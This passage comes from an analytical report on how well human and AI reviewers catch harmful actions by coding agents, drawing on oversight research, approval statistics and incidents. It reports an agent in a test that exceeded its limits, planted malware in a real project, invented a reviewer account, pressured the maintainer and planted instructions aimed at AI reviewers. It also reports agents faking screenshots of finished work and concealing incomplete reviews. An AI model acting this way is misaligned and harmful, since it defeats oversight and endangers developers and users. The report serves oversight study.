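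These trials make it plausible that an agent could persuade some engineers to approve something they shouldn't, but they can't provide a number for the shop's formula. Studies that do test reviewers have a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most controlled experiments on oversight use artificial tasks.

### Debate and AI critics

One proposed remedy is to give the reviewer a second AI that argues against the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate when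 the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, probably because the true answer was easier to defend.

An engineer using two AIs that debate would want the second AI to find and quote the passage about late answers in the bank's documentation. That only works if both AIs have the documentation and a program confirms the quotation. If neither has seen the documentation, they can argue at length about the code and never mention the double charge.

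Results for other tasks are less impressive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models to judge stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with advice from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but this second comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

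*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested human judges on disputed claims about COVID-19 and found them about 10% more accurate after a debate than after advice from one AI. This supports using debate for questions on which judges start with strong beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate helps people find faults in software.

Stronger agents are harder to oversee. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games. They estimated that when the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and 10% of the time in a game about hidden backdoors in code. Success in debates about a story therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that debates about a pull request would succeed.

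A critic is a simpler helper that only looks for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained at OpenAI. The critic found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

Critics have an advantage over summaries because a specific objection is easy to check. The engineer can test a warning that a late answer causes a double charge by sending one delayed test payment. A false alarm takes up a few minutes. "No problems found" can't be checked this way, so the engineer should give it much less weight than a warning.

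### Separate AI reviewers

A company could also let a separate AI decide what to approve, as Claude Code's classifier does for single commands. AI reviewers don't get bored, but they have other problems.

Reviewers may refuse more without getting better at finding faults. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studied AI verifiers that judged an agent's steps before they ran. When the verifiers were given longer stretches of work, their reasons for refusing good steps shifted from specific mistakes toward evidence they couldn't confirm. That caution is reasonable, but a verifier that can't see the evidence ends up refusing everything.

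A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested models on a simulated online shop's back office, where agents issued refunds and corrected stock records. In one test, a model saw a complete failed run and chose one action to change. In the other, it watched a run unfold without knowing the outcome and could replace one action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at the first test but the worst of five models at the second, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A small open-weight model was one of the two best at the second test. A shop choosing an AI reviewer should therefore measure how many harmful changes it stops, as it would for a human engineer.

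The reviewer also has to read the evidence. The agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Requiring them to share the work with helper agents increased the number of files read, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agents didn't disclose the gap. A log of which files the reviewer opened is therefore more reliable than the reviewer's statement that it checked everything, provided the reviewer can't edit the log.

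Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

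Telling the reviewer to be sceptical may not fix this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested models that saw answers from scripted peers. Instructions to stand firm made models better at resisting wrong peers but worse at learning from right ones. Having the model work out its own answer before committing was the only change that improved both, and it helped only in subjects where the model could do so. An AI reviewer can't work out the bank's behaviour from the code, so it needs the documentation or a test account.

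### Does raw evidence help?

Showing reviewers the raw evidence instead of a summary removes one source of error, but the result still depends on how well they can use it. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues could read every line of code and still missed 61% of the hidden faults. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the full trace as their least preferred display, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

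Reviewers can also have too little evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Wang and Wang of a coding agent whose human supervisor saw only the visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different faults in the code can produce the same output and the supervisor couldn't tell which one to correct. For example, a payment page looks the same whether or not a late response will cause a double charge.

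An agent's written reasoning can also look like raw evidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that such reasoning doesn't faithfully represent how a model reached its answer, so engineers should treat it as another summary.

Evidence from outside the agent can make a large difference. Suppose 10 of the shop's 40 harmful changes come from a false belief about the bank that the agent and an AI reviewer share. The reviewer misses all 10 and catches 27 of the other 30, so it stops 27 of the 40 and reduces the risk by a factor of 3.1. A trial that planted only ordinary bugs would have measured a catch rate of 90%, which implies a factor of 10.

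Adding a second AI reviewer with the same belief would divide the risk by at most 4, even if it caught every error except the ten shared ones. Giving the first reviewer a test account at the bank could reduce the risk much more. If that let it catch nine of those ten, it would stop 36 of 40 errors and actually divide the risk by 10.

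## Records of approval in everyday use

Companies also have records of the approvals people give in ordinary work, when their own files, patients or customers are at stake. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but the errors weren't planted, so nobody knows how many of the approved items were harmful.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to data Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

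The approval rate alone can't show how much of it is reflex. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is *more* than Claude Code's users do. Here are four reviewers who each get 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
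| Careful but fussy | 100 | 2,900 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 3,000 | 97% |
| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The fussy reviewer catches everything and the inattentive one catches nothing, but they have the same approval rate.

An approval rate is more informative when harm is common, because reviewers can't catch more harmful items than they refuse. If the shop's engineer accepts 97% of 1,000 payment changes, and 40 of the 1,000 are harmful, the engineer has caught at most 30 of the 40, or 75%. Harmful permission prompts are presumably much rarer than 3%, so reviewers could approve 97% of prompts and still catch every harmful one.

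The rise from 93% to 97% means that the refusal rate more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

The 97% also excludes every command that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything.

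Some people may switch off prompts because the agent runs in a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage. But if harmful commands were spread evenly across sessions, perfect review in the three quarters of sessions with prompts on would catch only 75% of them, reducing the risk by a factor of 4.

### What would count as evidence of rubber-stamping

Decision times are useful when they are very short. Someone who approves a 200-line script in one second hasn't read it. A long time proves less, because the person may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people take longer over more complex requests, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer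 measures.

Planting errors directly measures the share that reviewers catch, as in Anthropic's tester trial. Mitchell and colleagues also propose treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining.

A company can also look for harm among the items people approved. This is close to what a risk assessment needs, but it takes a lot of checking. If an auditor examined 3,000 approved commands and found none harmful, that would be reasonable evidence that fewer than one approved command in a thousand is harmful. But if only one request in a thousand was harmful before review, the reviewer may have contributed nothing. The auditor would have to find no harm in about 30,000 approved commands to support a claim that the reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests at that rate. The auditor would also have to recognise harm that the reviewer missed, perhaps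 because it was hard to see.

### Why people reject plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. So they don't simply accept whatever the agent presents.

There are several likely reasons. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done work that the user would have to throw away. One plan also replaces many small decisions. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, so many of the 39% may reflect only a preference for a different design. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones users accepted.

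The contrast still suggests that the same people pay more attention when the question is worth thinking about. In the payment case, an engineer who read in the plan that the agent will resend a charge if the bank hasn't answered within ten seconds might well ask what happens if the bank has already taken the money. The engineer would be unlikely to ask that when later prompted for permission to edit one file.

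Having the user approve a plan instead of each action only helps if the agent follows the plan, so the software would have to block actions outside it. Mitchell and colleagues also propose letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This would give the user context that a single command lacks, but it is only safe if the agent can still undo the work.

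### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also published figures on harm that was not prevented. The figures cover Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model scored each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

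Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at that level of severity or above, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier does most of the approving. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This seems to count against manual approval, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even now that auto mode is the default. Users who already worked that way would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval. This could produce a gap in production damage even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it.

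The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still have more harmful sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. This reversal happens whenever auto-mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They may well be flagged more often, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping. Longer sessions also contain more work, so even a fair count per session would be slightly unfair to auto mode.

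The grading adds some uncertainty too. People who expect no approval prompts may write more detailed instructions at the start, and the grading model could then count more of the resulting harm as requested. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's scores against human ones or say how many sessions the percentages are based on.

Estimating how much manual approval reduces risk also requires the percentage of comparable sessions without review that contained serious harm, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it was 6.5%, manual approval removed almost none of the harm, but if it was 25%, manual approval reduced the risk by a factor of about 4.

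So this is weak evidence that the classifier does better than people. It is stronger evidence that serious harm still happens in sessions where a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions, although an allow rule may have let some of the harmful actions through without an approval prompt.

### Why Anthropic still wants people to review production changes

The earlier Anthropic post gives a reason for the advice about production infrastructure. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

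Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards. So people had stopped at least some of them, possibly including some that the classifier missed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the project's history. Because the user knows what they meant, this is one of the few places where a person who actually reads the prompt should have a clear advantage over an automated check.

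The classifier has the advantage of never seeing the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and also removes the output of the agent's tools. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on these test actions. A company could try something similar with its human reviewers by showing them the user's request and the proposed action before the agent's explanation.

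Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. That seems right, but Anthropic gives no catch rate for such people, so the advice gives risk assessors no number to use.

### Cigna's claim denials

The clearest record of approval without much examination comes from health insurance, though it involves a simple matching algorithm rather than an AI agent. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the large American insurer Cigna. The algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

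According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

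According to a Cigna spreadsheet that tracked how many claims each doctor handled, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the doctor would have spent an average of less than ten seconds on each. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match but not to read a patient's file, and former employees said the doctors never saw one. The doctors therefore had little evidence beyond what the algorithm had already used, so they could hardly catch a denial that the file would have shown to be wrong.

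Nick van Terheyden's claim shows how this can go wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

One case doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said it was a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list was good, most of the denials may have been correct, but the doctors' signatures still added almost nothing.

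Appeals would not reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 30,000 denials were wrong and people appealed 5% of them, appeals would reveal only 1,500 of the errors. A software company that counts customer complaints to find what its reviewers missed has a similar problem.

Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny health claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Under the health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed other parts of the lawsuit, including the claims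 for unpaid benefits, and at this stage he was deciding only whether the case was plausible.

In August 2026, the two sides in the case filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking for more time. Under their proposed schedule, they would argue from October 2026 to March 2027 about whether the suit can cover a whole class of policyholders. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

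### Clinical alerts and pull requests

Hospital software warns clinicians about problems such as drug interactions and records when they override a warning. A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. If 50 of 1,000 warnings matter, a clinician who overrides 950 may have dismissed only the useless ones, or may have dismissed all 50 that mattered.

A change in the rate is more informative. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Ancker and colleagues (2017) on how workload and repeated alerts affect alert fatigue, and propose similar tracking for AI agents. If people override more warnings late in a shift and the warnings are much the same, fatigue is a better explanation than improved judgement. The equivalent with agents would be a reviewer who disagrees less often as the work gets more complex.

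Records of code review have the same limits. In the data from Gong and colleagues discussed earlier, reviewers accepted about 79% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. This rate is much lower than for permission prompts, so people probably look harder at finished code than at single commands. But some of the other 21% may have been drafts that nobody meant to accept. If 4% of the changes were harmful, as in the payment example, all of the harmful changes could be in that 21%, or none of them could.

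In the interviews that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. An engineer who made that assumption would accept the double charge.

Automating the permission prompts may also make code review harder. Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose to adopt it, so auto mode may not explain all of the increase. But if a team has 25% more changes to review and no more hours to review them, each change gets 20% less time. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs agents overnight and has finished pull requests waiting for review in the morning.

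### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people can't stay disciplined when they have to approve an agent's actions one after another. They will do a good job at first, he says, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He bases this on *normalisation of deviance*, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. His example, reported by The Next Web, is a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, responds to fewer after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

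Brandwine offers an analogy and his own experience but no measurements. The best support for his view is still the tester trial, where the catch rate fell as sessions went on.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it was acting for, and whoever deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. This may make people more careful about what they let agents do, but it doesn't stop a harmful action already under way. To stop harmful actions, which is what a catch rate would measure, Amazon also uses fixed rules against destructive actions and limits each agent's access. IBM also prefers accountability at every stage of development, and warns that relying on a human in the loop can become "liability laundering".

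Brandwine also says that an agent trying to delete and recreate a database will look for another way if it is told only that it lacks permission. He says explaining why the action is forbidden, for instance because it would disrupt a live service, works dramatically better. Refusing a request without giving a reason may therefore be a weaker control than it appears.

Reports about Amazon's outages are inconclusive. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that AI-assisted changes had been listed in an internal document as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one recent incident involved AI tools, and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread too far. It also denied having introduced new approval requirements for engineers.

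In that one incident, according to Amazon's statement quoted by Fortune, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Even on Amazon's account, the person who made the decision relied on the agent's evidence. A second engineer who read the same advice might have followed it too.

### A correct result from the wrong method

Approval records also miss errors that happen to do no harm the first time. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group.

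That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the lab's scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the mistake only when they checked how the agent got its answer. Anyone auditing approved results for errors would have counted this approval as correct, although the same method could fail on the next group of flies.

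Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can and can't do, a clear enough view of its actions, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly provide the last, because adding a confirmation button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent did. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about where American presidents were born. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

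The lab's lead researcher had a much quicker check for another task. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two legs should show them moving in opposite directions. If it didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could look fine even if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

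This is fieldwork, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. The scientists were also evaluating agents, which gave them more reason to examine the method than someone with a deadline might have.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader argument than Brandwine's. They think supervising agents erodes the abilities supervision needs. As agents do more of the work, people practise less and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

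Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries without checking them. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, agents learn to write more such summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. The training experiments by Wen and colleagues make part of this loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a risk and have no record of it happening in a deployed agent.

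One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, so the user has to keep track of a changing plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. However, their evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities is fairly thin. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Reviewers may also improve if someone tells them what they missed, as the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to.

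Others reply that reviewers mainly need better tools. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust the agent too much. A better interface also can't help much if the company rewards reviewers for speed, as Cigna's monthly scorecards may have done. Mitchell and colleagues would drop such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

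The hardest objection to answer seems to be that better agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no agent will be perfect, and that people disagree about what they want from one. Both points are true, but total harm can fall even if agents remain imperfect. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 actions are harmful today and reviewers catch 60% of them, so four get through. If a better agent takes one harmful action in 1,000, and its reviewers become so complacent that they catch only 10%, an average of 0.9 get through.

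The work would then be safer, even though the sign-off would reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.1, down from 2.5. A company that still used the old factor would expect 0.4 harmful actions per 1,000, less than half the actual number.

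## Incidents in which agents misled or pressed their reviewers

The records of everyday approval mostly concern people who had stopped looking closely, but in a few documented cases the agent also tried to influence its reviewer. The most serious case occurred in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.

### A hacking test with the internet switched on

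AISI gave seven models the hacking challenge of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. AISI counted 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs.

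| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that rate shouldn't be applied to other settings. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

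The mistake doesn't explain everything, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds.

### The pull request

In the worst run, an agent running Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, the code-sharing site, and wrongly concluded that the machine got its software from a project there called myNetwork. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

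The agent opened a pull request containing a *dropper*, a program that installs malware, and emailed the maintainer (the person who decides which changes go into the project) urging them to approve it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that asked a project's maintainer to accept a suspicious code change. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the request and posted a warning. The agent altered the code, said the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. "I don't think your warning is fair," it wrote. It then used a second account it had created to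 pose as another user who had reviewed the change independently and wanted it in the project.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request and confirmed that it contained a dropper. Demir didn't know he had been arguing with a machine until AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human," he said (Reuters interview, carried by Carrier Management, 2026).

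XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after the refusal, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back in. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended. SC Media reports that it also sent malicious downloads to the maintainer and another developer to try to obtain credentials that would let it accept the pull request itself. The agent was working to lower the probability that a refusal holds, which was the last factor in the earlier breakdown of the catch rate. With an ordinary contributor, that probability is close to 1 and gets little attention.

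AISI wasn't watching while this happened. On 28 July its security staff got an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They read the agent's activity, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Why the check held

AISI credits human review and ordinary security practice with stopping the worst outcomes, but adds that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

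The agent controlled much of the evidence under review. It wrote the explanation, supplied what looked like a second opinion, and edited its earlier activity after somebody objected. But it had to show the code to get it accepted, and Demir read the code. If the maintainer had decided from the description and comments alone, the maintainer would have had one stranger's warning to weigh against two users who said the change was fine.

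Running the code seems to have mattered even more. In Demir's account, the agent's arguments made him less sure of a correct conclusion, and watching what the program did restored his confidence. This is a single case, told afterwards by someone who turned out to be right, but it fits the experiments in which people did better with evidence that the AI hadn't written.

The isolation was also essential. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes a GitHub user testing code from one of the agent's other posts inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer. The agent briefly had full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials, but the container held none. An equally well-meaning user who ran the same code on an everyday laptop might have given the agent those credentials.

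It's less clear how much the sign-off itself helped. AISI writes that a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but SC Media reports that Demir, who was not the approver, raised the alarm first. He had no duty to review the request and found it by chance. The maintainer might well have refused it without him, but nobody can know. Company code is usually private, so an outsider like him would be unlikely to see such a request.

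The shop's engineer would be worse off in other ways. A pull request from an unknown account invites suspicion, while the shop's own agent has been right about 96% of the time. Malware also behaves strangely when it runs, but the double charge wouldn't show up in tests against the agent's simulated bank. The engineer would therefore need a realistic test bank as well as the isolation.

One catch in one attempt is also very little data. By the standard used earlier, it rules out only true catch rates below 5%, because a reviewer with a 5% rate would still catch a single malicious change one time in twenty.

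### What the October analyses added

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published a study of why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the episode a serious failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't respect the limits it was under.

Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its bounds. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for that reviewer. Nobody has confirmed that any of these attempts worked. They still show that an agent can try to manipulate AI reviewers as well as human ones, so a trial that plants only ordinary bugs would not test this part of the risk.

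In August, AISI couldn't tell whether the agent had known that its targets were real. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test as a simulation for AISI's companion report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less marked behaviour.

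So the agent may not have believed that everything was simulated, even though it said it did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A person who reads an agent's reasoning to decide whether to trust it might accept the agent's innocent explanation.

Both organisations found that newer models did this much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. The simulations can't distinguish between these explanations, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same results. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks, including creating fake identities, more often than GPT-5.6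 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Some experts think people are reading too much into the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. (She is not the Mitchell who wrote about pushing humans out of the loop.) She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, replies in the same article that similar behaviour keeps appearing at several developers, even though all have strong commercial reasons to get rid of it.

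Mitchell's point is a good reason not to expect fake reviewers in the shop's next pull request, because the shop's agent is working on a payment system rather than breaking into a network, and its developer's filters are on. The point is a weaker objection to the claim that agents *can* invent reviewers. Before July, a risk assessor could have treated an agent that invents colleagues to vouch for its code as hypothetical.

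Anthropic (2026) recounts how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from an autonomous agent built with the OpenClaw software. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It was pressuring him rather than giving him false evidence about the code. A reviewer who expects that kind of attack may find it easier to approve the next request, whatever the evidence shows.

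### XZ Utils, where the approval failed

People have used the same methods with more success. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators later suspected were fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He made Jia Tan a co-maintainer.

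In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers into many servers. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of something else when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He tracked down the cause and posted a warning to a security mailing list. By then, some versions of Linux used mostly for testing included the backdoor, but the versions that most servers run did not.

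| | XZ Utils | Mythos 5 and myNetwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent | More than two years | 34 hours |
| Invented supporters | Pressed for a new maintainer (suspected) | Vouched for the code |
| Who could approve the change | The attacker | Someone independent |
| What exposed it | A slow login | A stranger who read and ran the code |
| When | After release | Before approval |

The important difference is in the third row. Collin's decision to trust Jia Tan was a single approval that replaced all the later ones. After it, there was no independent sign-off whose catch rate could be measured. Jia Tan's earlier work was useful, and that was good evidence as far as it went, but it didn't show what Jia Tan would do with more access.

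Companies make a similar decision when they let an agent skip review because its record is good. If the shop's agent has made 500 safe changes to the website's wording, the engineer has some evidence that the next wording change will be safe, but much less evidence about changes to the payment system. A record built while somebody was checking every change may also not predict what happens once nobody checks.

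Freund discovered the XZ Utils backdoor by luck. He was looking at login times for unrelated reasons, which gave him a measurement the attackers hadn't supplied. A backdoor that slowed logins less might have reached ordinary servers, so the case doesn't show that somebody always notices.

An agent's attempts take much less effort than a person's two years of patient work. As with resubmitted changes, more attempts mean a greater chance that one succeeds. If reviewers stop 98% of such attempts, 50 independent attempts on different projects have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A catch rate that was good enough for rare human attackers may be too low if attempts come to require little effort.

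### False proof of finished work

In most documented cases of deception by agents, the agent can't finish a task, or finishes it by cheating, and produces something that looks like proof of success.

The largest careful collection of incidents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's wishes. METR scores each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

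An agent that had to show that a web application worked made a fake screenshot of it and presented that as evidence, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which draws on METR's report. The agent decided everything in the screenshot, so the image belonged with the agent-written summary at the bottom of the first table of evidence, though people probably trust a screenshot more than a written claim that the application works. Opening the application would have exposed the fake in seconds. A screenshot is better evidence if software outside the agent's control took it.

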